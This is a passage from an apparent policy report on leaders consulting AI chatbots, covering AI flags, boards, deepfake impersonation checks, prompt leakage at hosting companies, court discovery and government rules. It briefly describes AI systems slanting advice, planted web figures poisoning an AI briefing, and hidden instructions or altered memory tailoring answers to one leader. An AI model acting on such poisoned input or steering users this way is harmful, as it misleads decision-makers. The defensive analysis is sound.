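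Players who saw the best move gained most at the critical moment, but over the following moves they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who saw only the flag gained less at the critical moment but also played better afterwards. The flag alone gave expert players over 70 percent of the benefit of a recommendation, while weaker players got less. An experienced finance director may therefore need only "look at the loan in note 14", but a new minister may need to hear why the loan matters.

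The chess system was almost always right, but flags may be more valuable when the AI is biased, as in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. A biased system's recommendations made participants call the police more often for Black or Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions were about as even-handed as those made without AI.

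The warnings that *AI Watchdog* tested were also a kind of flag, and they reduced compliance even though people did not report noticing more manipulation. As the paper points out, a system that can protect people this way could also steer them, for example by flagging every doubt about one bidder and none about another. Leaders may also assume that unflagged passages are sound, so somebody should check a few of them.

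### Should the AI leave the room?

A final discussion without AI has some clear advantages. Members have to give their own reasons, and they cannot use AI to break a deadlock. Some groups predicting reoffending used it that way. Members also cannot type a leading question during an argument and read out the reply as if it were neutral.

However, deliberating without the AI does not remove its influence. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a simulated medical test with help from a biased AI system, and they repeated its errors when they later did the task without it. A board that has read a slanted briefing will bring the slant into the meeting, so the earlier steps matter more than keeping the AI out of the meeting.

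The strongest objection to a ban is that human discussions are often poor. In *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025) compared six boards of human executives with a simulated board of AI agents, all discussing the same business case. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, reports that human experts and AI assessors rated the boards on eight criteria, including the quality of the decision, the use of facts and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost everything. The assessors said that the human boards circled around the options and made little use of their papers, while the AI board cited figures and agreed on concrete next steps. The AI board did worse on the informal and personal side of governance.

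We can conclude less about real boards from this result than the title suggests. The experiment had only one AI board, and the assessors judged how its discussion and decisions looked, not whether the decisions would have worked. Clear language and firm next steps can make a bad decision look good, and the AI assessors may favour text that resembles their own. The experiment also compared people working without AI to an AI board with no human members, so it doesn't show what happens when a human board uses AI in its meetings. If directors ignore their board papers, the remedy might be help with reading them before the meeting.

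The hiring experiment with an AI facilitator is more relevant, because people and AI were in the same discussion. A strict ban on AI in deliberation would have prevented the gain seen in that experiment, although there was no gain in the experiment on choosing a city. In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves describe a year of bringing AI into a real executive team's meetings. They concluded that AI was valuable because it differs from people. They had no comparison team, so their account can suggest uses for AI but cannot show that decisions improved.

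Some uses of AI during a meeting carry less risk than others. Shekshnia suggested to Stern that AI could coach the chair by pointing out that one director has not spoken or that the group has lost sight of a good point. These comments do not directly favour an option, although a slanted system could still revive some directors' points and not others'. In IoD's *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), Brandon Hutcheson describes a family-owned European company that used AI to question the board's answers while the directors kept the decision. This is an anecdote, but the division of labour makes sense.

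A chair could therefore let the AI comment on the process but ban the question "What should we do?". If the directors need another fact, such as the size of a penalty for repaying the loan early, she can adjourn while an official asks the AI a neutral question and checks the answer against the contract. For a purchase that would be hard to reverse, or one that an outsider has a strong reason to influence, she could turn the AI off for the last discussion, provided the directors have had time to test its advice beforehand.

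## How can a team confirm that a message is genuine?

A team can confirm that a message is genuine by contacting the supposed sender through a channel that the message did not supply, such as a phone number already on file. Security specialists call this out-of-band verification. Unlike careful reading, it protects against impersonation. It is also safer than judging whether a voice or face is real, since people in recent experiments missed between a quarter and a half of the fakes.

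### The steps

Suppose the minister receives an email in her permanent secretary's usual style. It says that he has cleared the attached summary of the depot case and needs her signature by six. A few minutes later, someone who sounds like the finance minister phones to hurry her.

1. She pauses, and does nothing that either message asks for.
2. Her office contacts the permanent secretary on a number from its own directory, or someone walks down the corridor to ask him.
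3. They confirm the content as well as the sender, by reading out the recommendation and the main figure. He may really have sent a summary that morning, and somebody may have replaced it with another version.
4. If the decision would be hard to reverse, a second person makes a separate check before approving it.

Replying to the email or calling a number given in it would not help, because either could reach the person who wrote it. The phone call does not support the email either, because one impersonator could have made the call and sent the email.

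The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) advises people to find a number for the supposed sender independently and call it. If a known contact writes from a new number, the recipient should check it through a channel they have already confirmed. Searching the web for the number is riskier than using a directory. Another FBI notice describes criminals who posed as FBI staff using AI-generated videos and fake websites.

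A second approver helps only if the two people check separately. If each would wrongly approve one forgery in ten and their errors are independent, both will approve only one in a hundred. If the second person just asks the first whether they checked, both will still approve close to one in ten.

No office can follow the full procedure for every message, so it makes sense to reserve it for those involving payments, new bank details, signatures, login codes and confidential papers.

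### Arup and Ferrari

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. It invited him to a video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reports that he put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators in June 2024, describes the case without naming Arup. According to the police, the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings of the officer, so nobody on the call could respond to the employee. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

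The employee had some reason to think the call confirmed the email, but the fraudsters had arranged the call too. According to a Macao Government notice, staff discovered the fraud only when they later contacted headquarters. A rule requiring them to do so before the first payment could have prevented the whole loss, and even calling headquarters after the fifth transfer might have saved much of the money.

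Better computer security would not have stopped the fraud. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says that the criminals did not compromise any of the firm's systems. He later made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software, though it was not very convincing.

A recording can't answer an unexpected question, and even a live impersonator may not know the answer. Lepido (2024) describes such a case in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, citing unnamed people familiar with it. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition. They appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the number was unfamiliar. A caller then imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent well. He said he was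 using another phone because the deal was confidential, and asked for help with a currency transaction.

The executive noticed a faintly mechanical tone and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

It was a good question because the answer was recent and not public. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, someone who had broken into either man's mailbox could have found the answer. The executive also thought of asking only after he became suspicious. Under a call-back rule, the unfamiliar number alone would have been reason to call Vigna on his usual one.

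Teams can also agree on a secret word in advance. The FBI recommends one for families, and IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education body, passes on similar advice from the police. Anyone making a request should have to say the word, and the team should change it after use in case someone overheard. A real chief executive may forget the word or the book, so after a wrong answer the team should call back before accusing anyone.

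### Can people recognise a fake?

People often mistake a cloned voice for the real person's. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged a clone and the real voice to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) had 1,290 people listen to pairs of recordings of public figures and say whether the same person was speaking in both. Listeners said yes 69 percent of the time when both were real recordings of one person, 59 percent when one was a clone of the other speaker, and 26 percent when the recordings came from two different people. They therefore accepted clones almost as often as real voices, and they rejected real voices nearly a third of the time.

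Other experiments ask people directly whether a recording is real. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed people silent five-second videos of someone speaking. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested people on real and deepfake videos. The table shows the percentage of real and fake recordings that people judged correctly.

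| | Fakes | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Voices (Müller and Choong) | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| Silent videos (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6 | 76.0 |
| Videos (*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*) | 72 | 79 |

Players did worse than the voice average on fakes made with commercial systems, recognising only 61.3 percent of them. These systems are among the easiest for a fraudster to get. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people were just as confident when judging deepfakes as when judging real videos, but less accurate. An employee's certainty that she has seen her boss is therefore little reason for her colleagues to skip the check.

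People have also become more suspicious of real voices. Players recognised 64.1 percent of them as real in 2026, down from 72.7 percent in a similar game in 2021. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 calls and ten of them use a cloned voice. Staff who performed like the 2026 players would catch about seven of the ten, but they would also doubt about 3,600 genuine callers. In practice, staff expect callers to be genuine, so they would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more fakes.

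People's accuracy at detecting AI-generated voices varies widely between experiments. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviewed earlier work and found that many studies reported accuracy between 60 and 80 percent, while one reported 42 percent. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used recordings of scam calls, people classified only 37.5 percent of 16 clips correctly. It is safer to conclude that they did no better than guessing than that they did worse, because a separate measure put their ability to tell AI voices from human ones at about zero.

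None of these experiments tested employees listening to their own chief executive on a live call. Employees may do better than strangers, since familiarity helps people match voices. But the participants knew that some recordings were fake and had no angry superior pressing them for an answer, which may have made the task easier.

Teams can't safely rely on detection software to confirm that a message is genuine. Müller and Choong's detector was right about 94.5 percent of the time on voices, but they warn that such programs often fail on fakes from unfamiliar systems. On the videos in *DF26*, leading detectors performed close to chance.

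Official advice still includes tips for spotting fakes. The FBI suggests looking for distorted hands and listening closely to tone, although it also says that cloned voices can sound nearly identical to real ones. The Hong Kong Government suggests asking the person on a video call to turn their head. These tips can do some good if staff stop when they notice an obvious flaw and still make the call-back when a voice sounds flawless.

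### Training or an enforced procedure?

Organisations commonly respond to impersonation by training their staff. The best evidence on such training comes from phishing, in which a deceptive email tries to get someone to click a link or give up a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UCSD Health, a hospital system in California. The hospital system sent everyone simulated phishing emails and randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Whenever employees clicked a link in one of these emails, they saw their assigned training or, in the control group, only an error page.

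The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The wording of the email mattered far more. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a fake request about their Outlook password, while 31 percent clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues also found no measurable link between how recently people had completed their required annual security course and how often they clicked.

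Such a small improvement offers little protection. If an attacker sends five people an email that fools 31 percent of recipients, and they react independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 84 percent (1 − 0.69⁵). Training that lowers the rate by 1.7 points reduces that chance to 82 percent.

The training might have worked better if people had paid attention to it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to fail later than those who received one but did not finish it, though those who completed it may have been more careful to begin with. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier field study, found that voluntary training after a failed test did not help and may have made people more likely to fall for later emails.

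Short courses that promise to protect leaders from manipulation need the same scrutiny. Ho and colleagues cite research in which gains on security quizzes disappeared within four or five months, and in one case within a month. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief listening practice changed people's brain responses to fake voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices. Before buying a course, a team should ask for a trial with an untrained control group and a test some months later.

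An enforced procedure doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fake. If the payment system won't release a large sum until a second person has called the supposed sender and approved the payment, the first person can be fooled without losing the money. None of these training studies tested call-backs or second approvers. The argument for them rests on how impersonation works, and the benefit will depend on how often people follow the rule. Staff still need some training, mostly in how to carry out the procedure.

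### Why people skip the check

A message that needs an answer by six leaves little time to reach a permanent secretary who is on a train. The office should therefore decide in advance who can confirm a message on the permanent secretary's behalf, and what happens if nobody can. For a payment or a signature, the default should be to wait. Waiting will occasionally delay the response to a genuine emergency, so the office also needs a short list of easily reversed actions that can go ahead without confirmation.

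The fraudsters in the Arup and Ferrari cases said the business was confidential, which gives an employee a reason not to consult colleagues. A team can remove that reason by naming a few people who may always be told about a confidential request and requiring at least one of them to approve it.

Rank makes the check awkward. A junior official who tells a minister "I need to call you back" may fear that he is accusing her of lying. The minister can make this easier by announcing the rule herself, accepting call-backs without complaint and thanking the first person who delays one of her real requests. It is better still if staff can't waive the rule, because they can then say that the system requires the call. Letting the minister waive it by phone would also let anyone who sounds like her bypass the check.

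The second channel may also be compromised. An intruder who controls the finance minister's real messaging account can confirm the request from the correct number. The American Hospital Association (2025) reports an FBI warning that people impersonating senior American officials were trying to get into personal accounts, which they could then use to target others. The FBI later added that some asked for a login code that would let them copy the victim's contacts.

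The team should check the message using a different account and preferably a different device. If a minister's request came by WhatsApp, the office could call her landline or ask her private secretary to speak to her in person. The office also has to protect its directory, because anyone who can change the number on file can receive the call-back. Staff should confirm a new number through the old one or face to face.

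### Genuine messages with unsound advice

Out-of-band verification confirms who sent a message and what it contained, but not whether an AI briefing is sound. Suppose the team calls the permanent secretary on his usual number, and he confirms that he sent the summary with its estimate of 48 million for the depot. The AI system that drafted the summary may still have taken that figure from a page planted by a bidder, without his knowing.

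The call could even do harm if colleagues later describe the summary as "verified" and assume that someone has checked the estimate. While the permanent secretary is on the phone, the minister's office should also ask him where the 48 million came from and who compared it with the original documents.

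## Who can learn what leaders ask a chatbot?

A leader's question to a chatbot can reach the provider's staff and software, the companies that host or resell the AI model, courts, governments and thieves. Courts and thieves have obtained real users' chats. There is much less evidence that anyone has used such access to steer a leader's decision. But even a partial leak would help an impersonator. An email pressing a minister to approve a rail depot by six is more convincing if its author knows what she asked a chatbot that morning.

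### The route of one question

Suppose the minister is on a train and opens a chatbot on her own phone. She types, "What would we owe the bidders if we cancelled the depot?"

Her phone encrypts the question, so whoever runs the train's Wi-Fi can't read it, but they may still be able to guess the subject. A chatbot sends its answer in small pieces as it writes, and encryption doesn't hide the size and timing of those pieces. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) describes an attack called Whisper Leak, in which Microsoft's researchers used encrypted traffic to tell whether a chat was about a particular topic. They succeeded more than 98 percent of the time with models from several companies. This was a demonstration, and some of the companies have since added defences.

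The provider's computers normally have to decrypt the question to answer it. Software may then scan it for signs of misuse, and staff may read chats that the software flags. Providers also store chats for training, safety or business reasons. They may keep them for days, months or indefinitely, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

Other companies may handle the question too. The provider may rent its computers from a cloud company, or the app may pass the question to a reseller that runs the model more cheaply. If the chatbot searches the web, a search engine receives some version of the question. A copy also stays in the minister's chat history, where anyone who gets into her phone or account can read it.

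### What each kind of service promises

Chatbot services differ mainly in who holds a copy of the question and answer after the user gets a reply. A provider that offers zero retention promises to keep no copy of either.

| Service | Who normally keeps a copy | What the user has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | The provider | Privacy terms that may allow the provider to use and disclose chats |
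| Business account | The provider, for a period set by contract | The provider and its subcontractors keeping to the contract |
| Business account with customer-held storage | The customer | The customer's own security, and the provider's scanning software |
| Zero retention | Nobody | Every company that handles the question honouring the setting |
| Self-hosted model | The customer, if it keeps logs | The customer's own security |

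The terms can change within months and may be stricter for the strongest models. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced that it would keep all chats with its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to detect cyberattacks, but would not train on them. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that business customers disliked the policy and that OpenAI announced a zero-retention option in August.

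In November Anthropic began letting business customers store the 30 days of chats on their own cloud service. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer holds the encryption keys and that Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored chats. If the software finds something suspicious, the customer receives the details, while Anthropic receives an alert but no access to the chats. Metz also reports that OpenAI is testing "private inference", which would hide questions and answers from OpenAI even while its model processes them.

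If an organisation self-hosts a model, meaning it runs the model on its own computers, the provider can't read what leaders ask. But a badly configured system can give access to anyone on the internet. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers found 36,769 AI systems exposed on the open internet, only 2 percent of which had the kind of login check they looked for. The researchers counted only exposed systems, so their figure doesn't show what share of all self-hosted models is exposed.

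### An upload at the US cybersecurity agency

A leader can disclose information to a chatbot without any failure by the provider. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. According to Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*, the documents were unclassified but marked "For Official Use Only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* adds that the upload triggered security alerts and led to a review by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

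The department blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees at the time. Coyer, in *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives*, cites a CISA statement that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT under a temporary exception. The exception removed this protection for the agency's most senior official, who probably handled more sensitive material than most of the blocked employees.

Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala to ask whether the report was accurate, what the exception allowed and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files. These accounts contain no claim that an outsider obtained the documents. The alerts worked, but they came after the attempted upload, and similar alerts would probably miss a revealing question typed in ordinary words.

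### Shared links and leaking hosts

Users can also publish a chat by accident. Many chatbots let them create a link to a conversation, which seems like a private way to share it with a colleague. In February 2024 conversations with Google's Gemini appeared in search results, and in 2025 ChatGPT conversations did too. The ChatGPT users had ticked an option that let search engines find their shared chats, but many apparently did not understand what it did, and OpenAI withdrew the option. An official who wants to show the minister a chat should copy the text into an internal document instead.

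A leak at a hosting company is harder for users to prevent or notice. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the security company Dragos put web links and fake passwords, called canary tokens, into about two million prompts. Each token appeared in only one prompt, so if someone later used it, that prompt had leaked.

The test ran from July to November 2026. Cybernews reports that at least three AI providers had exposed data, and that thieves stole a couple of hundred fake keys for Amazon's cloud service. They tried some of the keys within hours and used them to make tens of thousands of requests. The test prompts were sent alongside real customers' prompts, which the thieves almost certainly copied too.

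Some prompts leaked without a break-in. Resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Some providers in the United States passed prompts to Chinese AI organisations, and one planted link turned up in a company's internal chat in China. Zero-retention settings did not always work. Moore told Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", meaning that the first company to receive a prompt may honour the setting while the next ignores it.

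The test prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach hundreds of models from many companies. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announces that it has removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 model connections, some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter did not name the three, but it linked to notices from Together AI, Phala and Novita. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises how each lost control of customers' prompts:

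- At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a password, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts from June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker broke into a server that was processing requests.
- At Novita, a configuration mistake sent some requests to the developer of the model for more than five months.

The test gives no overall leak rate, and it probably missed some leaks, because someone who wants to know a minister's plans can read her question without trying a stolen password, as a thief who wants to break into computers would. The test covered hosting companies that customers reach through an intermediary, so it is weak evidence about the risk to someone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly.

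### Can a court obtain the chats?

Courts can obtain chats from the user or from the provider. The Washington Post found that a growing number of Americans have had private chats made public in court, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, explains that American courts generally treat chats like emails. A court will probably expect a user to produce any relevant conversation that she can log in and export.

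A chatbot provider may have to keep a chat even after a user deletes it. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Katten reports that a more senior judge upheld the order, although OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations.

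OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, and the court later ordered it to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not cover OpenAI's main business product or customers with zero retention, so whether it covered a leader's chats depended on the service they used. Users of the consumer version were not parties to the case and could have done little about the order.

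Governments can also demand chats. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. US authorities may therefore be able to obtain the questions a European minister asks an American chatbot, even if those questions are stored in Europe.

Many leaders ask chatbots about legal problems, and they may expect the confidentiality a lawyer would give them. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. The work product doctrine separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

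In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner, whom a grand jury had indicted for fraud, had entered information from his lawyers into the chatbot and later shared the results with them. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it arrested him. According to Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?*, Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy terms allowed it to keep and potentially disclose what he typed.

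The ruling is narrower than it may sound. The defendant's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* quotes Rakoff's remark that a chatbot might arguably count as a lawyer's agent in other circumstances. Rakoff also left open whether the result would differ for a non-public AI tool or a provider with different privacy terms (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

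Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the decision flawed in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*. They suggest that, under its reasoning, a defendant who relied on an AI translator to talk to a lawyer would lose privilege.

Civil courts have been more protective. Mondaq reports that several have let people claim work product protection for material they prepared with AI. A Texas court did so in June 2026 for most of one party's ChatGPT conversations but also imposed disclosure duties, according to *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026) by Duane Morris, a law firm that represented a company in the case. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) cautions that most of the favourable rulings involved people without lawyers or a state rule that expressly protects a party's own material, so an executive whose company has lawyers shouldn't rely on these rulings.

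A business account may help to show that a user intended to keep a chat confidential, but Gunderson Dettmer says it does not create privilege by itself. The firm also notes that company chats have already appeared in court as evidence of what people knew and intended. Suppose a director considering the takeover asks, "Could shareholders sue us if we don't mention the rival's loan?" She might be asking so that she can disclose the loan properly, but an opposing lawyer could present the question as proof that she knew about the loan and thought of hiding it.

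### What questions reveal without any secrets

The minister's question about the depot contains no confidential fact, yet it reveals that cancelling is an option. If she asks the next day how quickly an old depot could expand, a reader learns which alternative she is considering. A question about the last date for withdrawing a tender suggests when she may decide. If she asks late at night whether ministers usually keep their jobs after a project is cancelled, the reader learns that she is worried about hers.

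Bayes' theorem shows how quickly such clues add up:

odds after the question = odds before × (chance of asking if she plans to cancel ÷ chance of asking if she doesn't)

Suppose a bidder thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the minister will cancel, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that ministers who plan to cancel would ask a chatbot about compensation 60 percent of the time, and other ministers 5 percent of the time. The question is then 12 times as likely from a minister who plans to cancel, so if the bidder learns that she asked it, the odds rise to 12 to 9, a probability of 57 percent. A second question that is four times as likely from such a minister would raise the odds to 48 to 9, or 84 percent. The bidder could use this estimate to lobby her colleagues or delay hiring staff.

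The calculation assumes each question is a separate clue. If the minister asked both because of one newspaper article, 84 percent is too high. She may also be testing an option she expects to reject, as good decision-makers often do.

Removing a minister's name from her questions would not necessarily hide who asked them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters soon identified one of them, a widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people with her surname. Identifying someone is easier than predicting what she will decide, but a minister's questions would often concern projects that only a few people control.

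Many chatbots also have a memory that carries details from one conversation into later ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "LLM"*, quotes results from CIMemories, a test that gave AI models invented users with more than 100 personal details each. The models then did tasks in which some details were relevant and others were inappropriate to mention. The worst model revealed up to 69 percent of details where it should not have. For GPT-5, the figure rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40, and to 25.1 percent when the researchers ran the same prompt five times.

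The users in CIMemories were fictional, and its designers chose tasks likely to make the models reveal too much, but a minister could easily have the same problem. If she asks the chatbot about cancelling the depot on Monday and has it draft a letter to a bidder on Friday, the draft might include the phrase "the current uncertainty about the project", which she would have to notice before signing.

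### Could someone tailor the answer?

Someone who knows which leader is asking, and what about, could tailor a misleading answer to her. The provider could do this by adding hidden instructions for one user. A hosting company or reseller could do it too, since it runs the model and sends back the reply. An intruder with access to her account might change its saved instructions or memory to bias every later answer in the same direction.

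An outsider who learns only the topic of the minister's question would still know which false figure to plant online for her chatbot to find, and wouldn't need to understand her personality. AI seems to persuade largely through factual claims, so the most useful thing to learn from her question may be which figure the decision depends on. Raising one compensation estimate from 5 million to 15 million could be enough to change her decision, even if the rest of the answer is accurate.

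Some parts of this risk have much better evidence than others.

| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Outsiders obtain users' prompts | It has happened at hosting companies |
| An observer identifies the topic of an encrypted chat | Researchers have demonstrated it |
| A secretly slanted chatbot changes people's decisions | Experiments with members of the public have found it |
| Someone reads a leader's question and alters the answer | None of the incidents described here involved it |

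The CISA upload involved a senior official, but nobody has reported that ChatGPT gave him manipulated advice. The lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring, because a leader would have trouble noticing an altered answer. But an attacker who can read a leader's chats may prefer only to read them, since changing an answer risks discovery.

### Ways to reduce the exposure

An approved business system is usually the best starting point, because its contract can limit data storage, training on that data and the use of subcontractors. But if the system is slow or refuses ordinary questions, leaders may turn to the chatbot on their own phones, or ask for an exception as the head of CISA did.

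Staff can ask for a leader, which keeps her name and personal history out of the chat. Wording the question neutrally also reduces sycophancy. But an observer can still see that the question came from the transport ministry, and more people inside the ministry learn what she is considering.

The ministry can make its questions less informative by asking the same ones about every large project, whether or not anyone wants to cancel it. Suppose this raises the chance of a question about compensation from 5 to 50 percent when the minister has no plan to cancel. The bidder who initially saw a 10 percent chance of such a plan would raise that estimate only to about 12 percent after learning of the question. The routine takes staff time and works only if staff ask about every project.

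Removing names and exact figures from a prompt helps when the remaining details don't identify the case. "How do governments usually compensate bidders?" is safe enough, though the answer will be more general than if the tender were attached. Automatic filters offer weaker protection. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out that a filter for passwords won't catch sensitive information that doesn't look like a password.

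Switching off memory stops the chatbot from carrying details into the wrong task, but the provider may still store the conversations. Deleting chats may conflict with a duty to preserve official records.

A ministry can run a model on its own servers so that its most sensitive questions never reach a provider. It then has to secure and maintain the model, and the models available for local use are often weaker than the best commercial ones. A court can still demand any logs. A ministry without good technical staff may be safer with an established provider than with a badly configured server of its own.

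An office can also test its own services with canary tokens. Someone puts a unique web link in a harmless prompt and watches whether anyone opens it. A visit is good evidence of a leak if the office has ruled out that the chatbot opened the link while answering. If nobody opens the link, that is much weaker evidence that the service is safe.

These precautions conflict with the advice to consult several models. Suppose every company that handles a question has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If a provider uses three other companies, four companies handle the question, and the chance of at least one leak is 7.8 percent (1 − 0.98⁴). If the minister asks three such providers, the chance rises to 21.5 percent (1 − 0.98¹²). The real probabilities are unknown, and providers that share a cloud company would add less risk than this.

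A team can keep some of the benefit of a second provider by sending it only a general version of the question, such as how to estimate compensation, and doing the calculations itself. Some cloud services also run models from several developers. If the contract prevents those developers from receiving the prompts, the team can compare models without giving each developer a copy.

Most questions don't need this much care. The minister can ask any approved chatbot how rail depots are usually financed. Her question about cancelling should go to one well-protected service, preferably from an official's account. If she wants to know whether she is personally liable, she should call a lawyer before asking any chatbot.

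## What rules bind ministers, officials and directors who consult chatbots?

Several governments now have rules on chatbots, but these mostly control which tools people use and what information they enter. Few limit how far a leader may rely on an answer, and there is little public evidence that anyone enforces them. Company directors have a firmer legal duty to think for themselves, although legislators wrote it with human advisers in mind.

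### What leaders have disclosed

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI tools for a "second opinion". Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes the kind of question he asks: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Euronews reports that he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, and that his spokesman denied that Kristersson had sent them any security-sensitive information. He became prime minister again after the 2026 election, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Kristersson wird erneut Regierungschef in Schweden* (2026).

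Asking a chatbot for the opposite view is a good habit, provided Kristersson forms his own view first. It may not give him an independent second opinion, though. He also said that public-sector staff use these tools widely, so his officials' advice may have come partly from the same chatbot.

New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT listed ten barriers, according to *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025). He had also asked which podcasts he should appear on.

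His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, were more cautious. Neither had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, Tech.eu reports, citing a 2026 information request. Narayan does use ChatGPT privately for "core research" and background information. Private and ministerial use are hard to separate, because ministers remember at work what they read in private. A government spokesperson added that AI tools support the work the two ministers direct. They may well, therefore, have read AI advice without using a chatbot themselves.

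### Rules for ministers and officials

The table compares the main rules. Those for South Korea's president, who published Gemini's answers in a political dispute, are not among them.

| | Do they cover elected leaders? | Which tools? | What about advice and decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK departments | Yes | Those the department has approved | Officials must read AI drafts of advice and verify the sources |
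| Irish departments | Mostly address staff | Varies, and some departments use none | Many bar AI from writing official documents |
| US executive agencies | Agency heads oversee their own agency's policy | Each agency decides | Extra safeguards where AI is a main basis for decisions about rights or safety |
| US House | Yes | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | AI may not make personnel decisions or finalise legislation |
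| US Senate | Yes | Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini | The policy is not public |
| Australia's Finance Department | Addresses staff | Depends on how sensitive the data is | People make the final decisions |

Britain has the clearest rules for leaders themselves. *Home Office* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, states that ministers, special advisers and officials may use only generative AI tools their department has approved. They may not use consumer chatbots for official business unless the department has specifically cleared them. The rules don't cover private use, so Narayan's background reading would probably be allowed.

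Each department chooses its own tools. The Treasury offers Copilot and HMT-GPT, an internal system that runs on Claude and ChatGPT, according to *Treasury* (Blake, 2026). The Foreign Office has cleared only Copilot, according to *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (Malhotra, 2026), so a Foreign Office minister can't compare two providers' answers within the rules.

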